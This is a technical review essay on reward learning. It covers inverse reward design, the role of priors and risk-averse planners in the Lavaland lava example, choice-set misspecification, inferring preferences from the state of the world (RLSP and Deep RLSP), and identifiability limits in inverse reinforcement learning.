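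A flexible network removes the averaging problem. It can give red cells a reward of −10 even if yellow cells get +1 and green cells −0.2, because the three colours are different inputs. But the training map has no red cells, so the network's value for red depends on its structure and starting weights. And if lava and dirt have identical features, no function of those features can give them different rewards. Bobu and colleagues (2022) make the general point that a finite set of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the model that combines them.

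Current methods still start from a list of features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) assumes a linear reward over a given set of candidate features, which a designer may write, a robot may learn or a language model may propose. The robot looks for features that people neglected while demonstrating a task. These vary more between demonstrations than features people controlled carefully, and the robot can ask about them. But it can compute this variation only for features on its list, so it cannot detect that a feature is missing from the list.

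Supplying features is legitimate, since an agent needs some representation. But it is unclear how much of the Lavaland result came from the data, because the researchers who chose the features knew that the test would contain lava. They gave the robot a lava indicator in one condition and a distinctive lava signature in another. A designer who had really forgotten about lava would not know to do either. A fairer test would fix the features first and then let someone else choose the hazard, including hazards that resemble safe terrain.

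## Candidate objectives and priors

With a lava indicator, candidate reward functions can assign different rewards to lava. How much these rewards vary depends on the prior, and the Lavaland training map cannot change that. This follows in a few lines from the formula for inverse reward design (IRD).

### Why the posterior for lava equals the prior

Split the weights into the lava weight ℓ and the list u of all the others. The training map contains no lava, so every route through it has a lava count of zero, whichever proxy the robot follows. The true reward of a proxy's behaviour is then

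w · φ̃ = u · φ̃ᵤ + ℓ × 0 = u · φ̃ᵤ

where φ̃ᵤ is the feature total without the lava entry. The lava weight therefore drops out of the numerator of the IRD posterior. It also drops out of the normalizing constant, because none of the other possible proxies leads to lava either. What remains is a likelihood L(u) that does not depend on ℓ:

P(u, ℓ | w̃, M̃) ∝ L(u) P(u, ℓ)

If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, then P(u, ℓ) = P(u) P(ℓ). Summing over u leaves P(ℓ | w̃, M̃) = P(ℓ), so the robot learns nothing about lava. A more reliable designer or more training maps would not help if none of the maps contains lava.

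If the prior links the weights for grass and lava, evidence about grass can shift the estimate for lava. For example, the designer might assume that people who dislike grass usually dislike lava too. The designer has to write that link into the prior, since nothing on the training map supports it.

The two-sensor condition works similarly. Let a be the weight on sensor 1's target indicator and b the weight on sensor 2's. In training, the two indicators always have the same value x, so they contribute ax + bx = (a + b)x, and behaviour depends only on the sum a + b. Training can narrow down the sum, but the prior alone determines how any given sum divides between the sensors.

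Suppose the prior for every weight is uniform from −1 to +1, and training has established that the two target weights add up to 1 and the two grass weights to −0.2. Then a, the weight on sensor 1's target indicator, can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the weight on sensor 2's grass indicator can be anywhere from −1 to 0.8. A lava cell that sensor 1 registers as target and sensor 2 as grass earns the sum of these two weights, which is between −1 and 1.8. A cell that both sensors register as target earns exactly 1 under every candidate, so a robot that plans for the worst candidate goes there. The training data contribute to this choice by establishing the value of the real target, but the doubt about the lava cell still comes from the prior.

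### Lava and gold under the same prior

For example, a robot with such a posterior might have to choose between two routes to the target, with a reward of −0.1 per step. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, while the detour takes nine steps and avoids it. The robot knows every weight except ℓ. The total reward is −0.5 + ℓ for the direct route and −0.9 for the detour, so the detour is better if ℓ is below −0.4.

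Suppose the prior for ℓ is uniform from −1 to +1. Its mean is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward values the direct route at −0.5 and drives through the lava. IRD alone would not prevent this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that maximizing expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty in the inferred weights.

Risk-averse planning makes the robot likely to avoid the lava. The robot draws a sample of candidate objectives from its posterior and judges each route by the candidate that scores it lowest. With nine draws, the lowest lava weight averages −0.8, which gives the direct route a value of −1.3. The robot crosses the lava only if all nine weights are above −0.4. Each weight has a 70% chance of that, so the robot takes the detour with probability 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. With a single draw, the probability would be 30%.

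Now suppose we change only the prior, so that it runs from −0.3 to +1. The direct route is then worth at least −0.8, which is still better than the detour's −0.9, so the robot never takes the detour, however many candidates it draws. The lower end of the prior also limits how far the robot will go to avoid an unknown cell. If the lower end is −1, the robot will accept fewer than ten extra steps, and if it is −10, almost a hundred.

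Replacing the lava with gold does not change these calculations, because the training map had no gold either. With the original prior, the robot still avoids the gold 96% of the time. The detour raises the total reward by 0.6 if the unknown cell is lava worth −1, and lowers it by 1.4 if the cell is gold worth +1. If lava and gold are equally likely, avoiding the cell lowers the reward by 0.4 on average.

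Caution can still be the right policy, because lava may destroy the robot and gold will probably still be there tomorrow. But the symmetric prior does not contain these beliefs about what unfamiliar terrain is like and how harmful a mistake would be. The designer adds them by choosing a pessimistic planner.

### Choosing the planner

There are several ways to plan for the worst case. One, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in an appendix, scores a whole route under each sampled candidate and uses the lowest total. Another takes the lowest reward that any candidate gives for each step and adds these up. The step-by-step method is more pessimistic because it can combine penalties from different candidates. For example, if one candidate gives lava −1 and flowers +1, and another gives lava +1 and flowers −1, a route that crosses one cell of each earns 0 under both candidates. The step-by-step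 method scores it −2 because it uses the first candidate's reward for lava and the second's for flowers.

Before the main experiment, the researchers compared every combination of these methods and several reference points, which set the terrain or route that counts as zero. Whether the robot scored whole routes or single steps made the biggest difference, and scoring single steps was substantially more robust. They suggest the reason is that the robot has only a limited sample of candidate objectives. When it scores whole routes, it can find the worst case only if a single candidate in the sample is bad for every terrain at once. When it scores single steps, it needs only one bad candidate for each terrain.

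In the earlier example, with two unknown terrains and nine draws, there is about a 92% chance that each terrain has a weight below −0.4 in at least one draw, but only about a 57% chance that both have such a weight in the same draw. The more cautious method thus compensates for a small sample partly by assuming combinations of dangers that may be unlikely under the posterior.

This comparison used the same feature encodings as the lava-indicator and two-sensor conditions, so the good results in those conditions partly reflect the selection. The conditions with 50 numbers per cell test the planner more cleanly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. For instance, if the starting cell counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

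*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared four cautious planners on 12-by-12 grids. Two used each cell's worst reward among 10 or 100 sampled candidates. The other two used each cell's average reward minus 1 or 100 times its variance. The variance penalty with a multiplier of 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low uncertainty.

In the lava example, however, that setting would send the robot through the lava. A weight that is uniform between −1 and +1 has a variance of ⅓, so the direct route scores −0.83 and the detour −0.9. A multiplier of 100 would make the robot accept more than 300 extra steps to avoid the lava. A planner that works well on one set of maps can fail on another, and the robot cannot choose the multiplier from its training data.

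Liampas also found that cautious robots tended to stay near the start and sometimes ignored the goal, a problem known as "blindness to success". While the robot was still unsure of the reward, caution greatly reduced the reward it earned. This loss disappeared at about the time a robot with no caution also began to act optimally. Liampas adds that with a large enough variance penalty, a robot could choose an action that is certainly harmful over a useful one with an uncertain reward.

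*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* involves a similar choice, since someone has to decide how closely a proxy must correlate with the true reward to be included. This threshold affects the agent's caution much as the lower end of the prior does in the lava example.

### The value of knowing what training never tested

Defenders of IRD can accept all of this and still argue that the robot has learned something useful. Its posterior is narrower than its prior for grass but not for lava, so unlike a robot that follows the designer's proxy literally, it can tell which of its beliefs the proxy supports.

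A rule much simpler than IRD would also pass the lava-indicator test: the robot could avoid any cell with an indicator that was always 0 in training. This rule requires no posterior and no model of how designers write rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared IRD only with the literal robot, so their results do not show how much IRD improves on such a rule.

IRD should do better than the simple rule when a feature appears in training without affecting the route. Suppose the training map has a pond in a far corner. The simple rule would treat ponds as familiar and therefore safe. An IRD robot would infer only that the pond is not attractive enough to justify the trip, so it could still be very bad. On a new map with a pond in the way, a cautious IRD robot would go around it. The training data would then contribute to the robot's caution, but the Lavaland experiments did not test this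 case.

A single relevant observation would help the robot more than any amount of pessimism. Suppose the training map had offered the same five-step and nine-step routes, and a designer who makes no mistakes had written a proxy that led the robot to take the detour. The lava weight would then have to be below −0.4. Its posterior would be uniform from −1 to −0.4, with a mean of −0.7, so even a robot that maximizes expected reward would avoid lava. If the cell had been gold instead, the proxy would have led the robot across it. The posterior for the gold weight would run from −0.4 to +1, with a mean of 0.3, and the robot would collect the gold.

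Knowing which features a person neglected in demonstrations can also make later questions more useful. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a robot arm that learned from ten demonstrations in which the person had neglected one or two features. The robot's beliefs about those features were misleading, so the researchers erased them, leaving the weights open, before the robot asked the person to compare pairs of movements. Across 20 combinations of task and neglected features, this method scored 13.0% higher than the standard one after five questions. In the best case, it scored 30.8% higher after four questions.

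A study with 12 people also found a significant improvement, although the researchers told the robot which feature had been neglected. In the simulations, the robot had to work this out itself, and it sometimes erased what it had correctly learned about a well-taught feature. When that happened, it did worse at first than a robot with the correct diagnosis, until the answers made up for the loss. These results support the defence when someone is available to answer questions. The Lavaland robot had nobody to ask, so it could only avoid what it was uncertain about.

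### Where the prior comes from

One NIPS reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior, while acknowledging that there would be no universal answer. The published paper includes a prior in its formula but does not specify the one used in Lavaland. The omission matters little for grass and dirt, because the proxy provides evidence about them, but the robot has only the prior to rely on for lava.

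A designer with no opinion about the weights might choose a uniform prior, but must still choose its range. In the lava example, raising the lower end of the range from −1 to −0.3 made the robot cross the lava every time. A prior that favours simple rewards would probably give lava a weight of zero, with the same result. A designer who knows about lava can choose a suitable range, but could also have penalized lava in the proxy.

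A very wide prior is attractive because it is more likely to include the true reward. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain that this matters for a robot that will act somewhere new, where a reward that only matches the true one in training is not enough. But they also want the distribution to be informative, because an agent that tries to keep every possible objective achievable may end up doing nothing.

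Krasheninnikov and colleagues also give an example of what can go wrong when the list of candidates has a gap. Alice's assistant can book a flight that costs $1 and takes nine hours, or one for $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. One candidate puts a weight of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour, which makes the one-hour flight best. The other reverses these weights, which makes the $1 flight best. If Alice cares about both, with weights of, say, −4 per dollar and −6 per hour, she will prefer the $6 flight.

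Suppose the assistant considers only the two extreme candidates, gives them equal prior odds, and assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. It then sees Alice take the $6 flight. This choice is unlikely under both candidates, but almost 10¹⁴ times as likely under the one that puts most weight on time. The assistant becomes practically certain of that candidate and books the $9 flight next time. Bayes' rule compares only the candidates on the list, so the posterior can put nearly all its probability on one candidate even when all of them are wrong.

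Reward inference can also work without prior probabilities. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the feedback. In Lavaland, this set would contain every possible lava weight, so the worst case would have no limit unless the designer set one. The set also depends on how the researcher assumes people choose. Given the same observations, assuming that a person acted optimally produces a smaller set than allowing for suboptimal behaviour. A small set may therefore result from a strong assumption about the person rather than from good evidence.

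### The options a person chose among

The designer also supplies a list of the options the person could have chosen, and the likelihood depends on it. In IRD, these options are the proxies the designer could have written. When a robot learns from a demonstration, they are the other routes the person could have shown it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when this list is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she does not notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

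The researchers tested such errors on four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another set. The robot's prior always included the true reward, and the researchers fixed the weight on the goal at its true value. For each type of error, they generated six random pairs of sets and tried them on all four grids, for 24 runs per type. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

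| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real options and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real options and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real options and some others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real options and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every type of error, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour much. The large mean in the last row comes from a few very bad runs, and the worst of them, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it. With only 24 runs per type, the exact averages are not reliable, but the way the worst runs fail is clear. The person had only poor routes to choose from and picked the least bad one, which was the worst route on the robot's list. The robot concluded that the person wanted to spend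 more time walking and touch more lava, when the person wanted less of both.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that these errors cause no regret on average if the person makes the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles reversed. Swapping the sets then turns a loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. Real errors are unlikely to be this balanced, since a robot may consistently overestimate what people notice or can do.

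In a fifth grid, the researchers replaced the random sets with a plausible human bias. The person considered only routes that end at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This extra route led to a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming too many options. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends the opposite. In its example, a person wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't control it well enough to avoid spilling some. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement may conclude that the person wanted to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that when people choose perfectly among their real options, assuming too many options can make the robot certain of the wrong reward. If the robot assumes too few, at worst it learns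 nothing. When it assumes the demonstrated movement was the only one possible, every reward explains that movement equally well, so the posterior equals the prior, as it does for lava.

The experiment by Freedman and colleagues does not clearly support their advice to assume a long list of options. When the robot assumed only some of the person's real options, mean regret was 0.04. When it assumed extra ones, regret depended on whether the person could choose the best route, and averaged 0.228 when they could not. The best argument for a long list is that a short one may still include options the person did not have while leaving out some that they did, and this combination produced the worst runs.

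Jonnavittula and Losey reduce this risk by building the list from the person's own demonstrations, adding slightly noisier or simpler versions of each movement. Ten people taught a real robot arm three tasks with a joystick that prevented them from showing exactly what they wanted. Their method estimated the true rewards more accurately than one that assumed people could make any movement, and led to lower regret. It still relies on the researchers' idea of a simpler movement, and they had to tune its settings.

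People reveal their options slowly because they tend to repeat the good ones. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, the chance of seeing the worse movement in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

People may miss the difference that matters even when they compare only two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the comparisons that developers use to train language models. When people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing proves that the choices alone generally cannot separate how much people value a difference from how much attention they paid to it.

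Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. If people easily notice that B beats C but barely notice that A beats C, the standard model can rank B above A. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, votes contain more circular preferences than chance would produce, and no single reward score can represent such preferences. In a study of visual comparisons, Xing found that response times and eye movements carried information that the choices did not about the size of a difference.

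## Known dynamics, starting points and time spans

To list the routes a person could have taken, a robot must know where each step leads, where the person started and how long they had. A demonstration shows the starting point and the duration, and gridworld researchers usually give the robot a simulator to tell it where each step leads. All three inputs matter more when the robot sees only the state in which someone left a room and not the route they took.

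In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tried to infer people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she did not care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it whole.

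### Adding up the possible pasts

The method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot observes a state s₀ and assumes that Alice began acting T steps earlier, in a state s₋T. A possible past is a complete sequence of states and actions that leads from s₋T to s₀. Under candidate weights w, its probability is

P(past | w) = P(s₋T) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, w) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The product runs over the T steps. At each step, a version of the Boltzmann rule gives the probability that Alice picks the action, and the dynamics give the probability that this action leads to the next state. The robot never saw any of these steps, so it adds up all the pasts that end in the observed state:

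P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | w)

Suppose a vase stands in the top middle cell of the six-cell map, each step has a reward of −1, and Alice has walked from the start to the goal. The direct route takes two steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes four steps and leaves it intact. The robot considers two hypotheses, that Alice is indifferent to the vase or that breaking it has a reward of −4 for her. If she chooses between the two routes by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she takes the detour 12% of the time if she is indifferent and 88% of the time if she minds. With even prior odds, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that she minds from 50% to 88%.

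The same vase is much weaker evidence under other dynamics. If somebody replaces broken vases overnight, the robot finds an intact vase whatever Alice wants, and the probability stays at 50%. If stepping on a vase breaks it only one time in ten, an intact vase has a probability of 91% under one candidate and 92% under the other, so the robot learns almost nothing.

Even a small gridworld has too many possible pasts to list one by one, so Shah and colleagues use dynamic programming, which works forward through time and keeps a running total for each state. The program updates the weights by the average adjustment it would make if it had seen each past as a demonstration, counting each past in proportion to its probability given s₀ and the current weights. It repeats this until it reaches a single best estimate, with a Gaussian prior that pulls the weights towards zero.

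Shah and colleagues call known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic, but argue that a robot that observes only one state, s₀, needs them. Without the dynamics, it is hard to tell whether Alice caused a feature of the room or whether it would have been there anyway. The robot cannot learn the dynamics from s₀, because a single state contains no transitions.

### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

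The researchers built a set of small environments in which the robot's specified reward usually leaves out something Alice cares about. They wrote a separate list of features for each one:

| Environment | Hand-coded features | What the specified reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Number of broken vases, standing on a carpet, each door location | Broken vases |
| Toy train | The same, plus whether the train is broken and each train location | Broken vases and trains |
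| Apples | Apples in baskets, apples on trees, carrying an apple, each location of the agent | Everything (the specified reward is zero) |
| Batteries | Number of batteries, whether the train is running, each train location, each door location | Nothing in the easy version, a running train in the hard one |
| Far-away vase | Same as the room with vase | Broken vases |

The RLSP robot added the reward it inferred to the specified one, using a tuned constant to balance the two. For comparison, one robot followed the specified reward alone. Another also received a penalty for any difference between the current features and those it first observed. A third used relative reachability, which penalizes making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. In these tests, the RLSP robot knew Alice's starting state.

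| Environment | Specified reward alone | Penalty for changes | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
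| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train example shows how RLSP uses the known dynamics. The train moves along its track by itself, so its location is no evidence of what Alice wants, and RLSP gives the location features no weight. The robot that penalizes changes breaks the train immediately to keep it where it was.

In the apple environment, the basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. The RLSP robot infers that she wants apples in the basket and continues harvesting them. In the battery environment, one of two batteries is gone and the train is running. The robot infers that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would have led to almost the same state. The confusion is harmless here, since either preference gives the robot a reason to put the last battery in the train.

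These results are better than lava avoidance because the robot learned to do something useful that nobody asked for. But the features limited what it could learn. A designer who forgot to penalize broken vases had still given the robot a count of them, similar to how the Lavaland robot had an indicator for lava.

In the last environment, the RLSP robot walks over the vase. The vase is far from Alice's shortest route, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The intact vase is therefore no evidence about her preferences, and the result depends on the prior, as it did for lava. But while the Lavaland robot planned for the worst case, RLSP returns a single estimate of the reward. Without evidence, the estimated reward weight on broken vases stays near zero, so the robot acts as if breaking the vase doesn't matter.

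Shah and colleagues also describe a version that samples from the full posterior, and suggest using it for risk-averse planning. It was slower and noisier in early trials, so they did not test it further. The two penalty methods avoid breaking the far-away vase without learning anything about Alice, because they discourage every kind of change.

### Where Alice started and how long she had

A real robot would rarely know where Alice started, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior over all possible starting states. The robot now avoided breaking the far-away vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route to her goal from there would have gone through the vase.

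In the six-cell example, if the robot is certain that Alice's route led past the vase, the probability that she minds breaking it is 88%. If the robot is certain that it did not, the probability is 50%, and if it gives the two cases even odds, the probability is 63%. Shah and colleagues say that uncertainty about the start can, counterintuitively, improve the results, because it makes the robot consider more varied pasts. In the room with the vase, this uncertainty also removed a spurious liking for carpets.

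In the far-away room, though, Alice actually started in the bottom left corner and never had a reason to go near the vase. The robot infers that she cares about the vase by considering walks she could have taken but didn't. This inference is correct because the designers had decided that Alice cares about vases. The robot would have inferred the same dislike of breaking a worthless cardboard box in that spot if it had a feature for broken boxes.

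Elsewhere, the uniform prior changed little. The robot still harvested apples, although its estimated reward for apples in baskets fell because the basket might already have held one or two when Alice started. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need not be particularly careful with this prior, though they add that the result may be specific to their gridworlds.

The assumed time span T matters more. If T is too short, the robot stays uncertain, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If T is too long, the effect depends on whether Alice was avoiding something or working towards it. Suppose Alice crossed the six-cell map once, but the robot assumes she crossed it three times without breaking the vase. The probability it assigns to her minding a broken vase rises from 88% to 99.8%. The robot is overconfident, but it still walks around the vase.

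Assuming the wrong time span can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose Alice can pick an apple or rest on each turn, follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and has picked two apples. If she had three turns, the data fit best when the reward for picking is ln(2/1), or about 0.7, higher than the reward for resting. If the robot assumes she had 100 turns, the best-fitting difference is ln(2/98), or about −3.9, and the robot concludes that she avoids picking apples.

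Shah and colleagues found this pattern. With T set too high, the robot still learned what not to do but got worse at harvesting apples. It also did worse with the batteries, because the only past that fit was one in which Alice waited until the 98th of 100 steps to put a battery in the train. Performance usually fell no lower than that of a robot following the specified reward alone. This limits the damage from a wrong T, but a robot at that level has lost what it could have learned from the room.

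### Learning the models instead

In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues tried to replace the hand-built parts with learned ones. Their method, Deep RLSP, is for environments with too many states for dynamic programming. It samples possible pasts by working backwards from the observed state with two neural networks. One predicts the action Alice has just taken, and the other predicts the state she took it in.

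After several backward steps, the program has a plausible starting state. It then simulates forwards from that state, using a policy trained on the current reward estimate, and compares the features along the two paths. If Alice likes breaking vases under the current estimate, the vase breaks on the forward path but stays intact throughout the backward path. The program then lowers the reward for broken vases. It stops adjusting the weights when the features on the two paths match.

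It would be natural to let a third network learn the reward directly from the raw state. Lindner and colleagues explain that this would probably give a degenerate reward:

R(s) = 1 if s = s₀, and 0 otherwise

This reward explains why Alice ended up in s₀, but it applies only to that exact state. If the robot moves one step, the reward is 0 whether or not the vase is broken. One state contains too little information to show which of its properties matter. The researchers therefore kept the reward linear in a set of features and learned the features separately. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct states from random behaviour, and used its 30 internal numbers as the features.

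The dynamics were harder to replace. Deep RLSP still needs a simulator to run the forward paths, produce training data for the backward models and correct those models' errors. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned forward model, the rewards and policies did not transfer to the actual environment.

The starting state and the time span became less important because the researchers trained the backward models on many kinds of paths, which discards information about where Alice began. They made training gradually harder by lengthening the time span, T, from 1 step to 10. Results got worse when they extended it to 30, because small errors in the backward model accumulated.

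They tested the method on simulated bodies: a pendulum to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" that runs forwards or backwards, and a one-legged hopper. In place of Alice was a program trained on the true reward, and Deep RLSP saw 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. One rival method, feature averaging, ignores the past and simply rewards resemblance to the average features of the observed states. Another, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), copies behaviour and also received the action and next state for each observed state. With 10 states, the average scores over three runs were:

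| Task | Program trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Feature averaging | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Feature averaging did better than Deep RLSP on three of the five tasks, by a wide margin on the backward cheetah. With a single observed state, it did better on four. Lindner and colleagues suggest that one state specifies running very well. A state in this simulator includes the speed of every joint, so a single state from a running cheetah already records how it is moving. Deep RLSP's good cheetah scores are therefore weak evidence that simulating the past helps.

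On the pendulum, feature averaging fails and Deep RLSP sometimes works, but with extra training data from the researchers. A pendulum under random control falls almost immediately, so the backward model never learned what a balanced one looks like. The researchers therefore added recordings of an expert program balancing the pendulum. Even then, Deep RLSP's average score of 335 has a standard error of 333, which is what one nearly perfect run and two failures would produce.

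The better evidence for the method comes from two unusual skills, balancing on the front leg and leaping. Only Deep RLSP and GAIL came close to reproducing them, and Deep RLSP learned a fairly good version of balancing from one state. The researchers judged this from videos because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

Lindner and colleagues also tested Deep RLSP in the gridworlds of the 2019 study. They kept the predefined features there, because training a network to compress states does not favor the right features. The network would treat a door, for example, as one location among many. With the predefined features, Deep RLSP behaved correctly wherever the original method had.

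In the ordinary room, the agent using feature averaging broke the vase only because the designers had chosen a feature that counts broken vases. That feature is 0 in the observed state, so it gets no weight. Lindner and colleagues note that averaging would probably have worked if the feature had counted unbroken vases.

They also had to decide how much weight to give the inferred reward relative to the specified one. They had deliberately written specified rewards that cause bad behaviour, so they raised the weight of the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. A household robot could not use this rule, because it would not know in advance that its instructions were wrong.

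### Watching a person under different dynamics

In the work described so far, the designers supplied one set of dynamics, and the robot learned from behaviour under those dynamics. Several theoretical results concern how much more an observer can learn by watching the same person act under different dynamics.

Suppose we colour the six-cell map like a chessboard, add 5 to the reward of every cell with the start's colour, and subtract 5 from the others. The colours alternate and the goal has the start's colour, so the changes cancel on every route, like the earlier bonus for stepping down. An observer therefore can't detect this preference by watching Alice walk. Suppose we then change the dynamics so that she can also stand still and collect her current cell's reward again. With this preference, she would stay at the start forever and earn 4 on each turn. If she walks to the goal instead,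 the observer can rule the preference out.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity a single environment leaves. They assume that the person follows a Boltzmann-type rule and that the observer knows the policy π, the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the rationality parameter β exactly. The observer can then choose any number v(s) for each state and find a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly:

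r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. A map of 36 cells with four moves in each has 144 unknown rewards. The four move probabilities in a cell add up to 1, so behaviour provides only three independent numbers per cell, or 108 in total, leaving 36 free numbers, one for each cell. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same person also acts under sufficiently different dynamics, or with a different discount factor, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant.

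Gridworld rewards usually depend only on the state, which removes much of this freedom. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), one environment can then be enough, but only if its dynamics meet a certain condition. The chessboard map doesn't meet this condition unless the person can also stand still. States the person never visits are a separate problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for a fixed start and fixed dynamics, changing the reward in those states has no effect on behaviour.

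*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test of whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. It checks whether the two sets of dynamics provide enough independent equations to solve for the reward. The test is easier to pass when the designer allows fewer features, so hand-built features help here too, provided they include the right ones. However, small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the result.

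Rolland and colleagues also prove that some preferences cannot be inferred, however many environments the observer sees. If the weather changes independently of what people do, a liking for sunshine adds the same total to every plan, so it never affects a choice. This is harmless until a machine can influence something that people could not. Shah and colleagues give the similar example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there but did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

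Recent work uses these results to choose what the learner sees. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two gridworlds with the same two features, where one layout narrows down the reward more than the other even if the learner sees every optimal route. The paper's algorithm picks a few layouts that complement each other. In a lava gridworld, it needed demonstrations from 5.5 layouts on average, and the learned reward led to almost no regret on ten new layouts. Spreading the same number of demonstrations evenly over the training layouts left some regret. But the designers provided four features, two of them about lava, and the teacher had access to the true reward.

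Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. In a test with 100 random mazes, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose as from 100 when it went through the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes with no way to reach a goal. If the person demonstrating wanders at random in such a maze, the learner can conclude that no reachable cell is better than another.

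Villin and colleagues also bound the loss when the learner uses its inferred reward in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks with more demonstrations. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations there do not reduce it. Lava that appears only on the test map is an extreme case. Their method also takes the features and β as given.

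All of these results assume that the observer knows the dynamics and that the person holds the same beliefs about them. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about the dynamics all at once. By their count, the 36-cell map has 5,293 unknowns and only 108 independent choice probabilities. Knowing the rewards helps but may not be enough. Batra (2026) proves in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* that even an observer who knew the best action in every state, for every possible reward on states and actions, could not always identify the real dynamics.

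Researchers can sometimes make up for missing information with an uncontroversial assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. The researchers restricted the form these beliefs could take and assumed that every server wanted to win the game.

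## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the values of an imperfect agent

A tennis player who wanted to lose, but failed at every attempt, could hit exactly the same serves as one who wanted to win. No recording of their matches would show the difference, so when we watch tennis we assume, usually without noticing, that the players want to win. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved more generally that if an observer knows nothing about how well a person pursues their goals, the person's behaviour is compatible with any goals.

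### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two objects. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the map from a reward function to behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. The result is the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

A perfectly rational planner maps each reward function to the best policy for it. The Boltzmann rule is a different planner that adds a particular kind of random error.

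Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the dynamics and the whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every state. The observer would therefore learn nothing by watching for longer. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward R, and any pair with p(R) = π is a candidate.

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, including R. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

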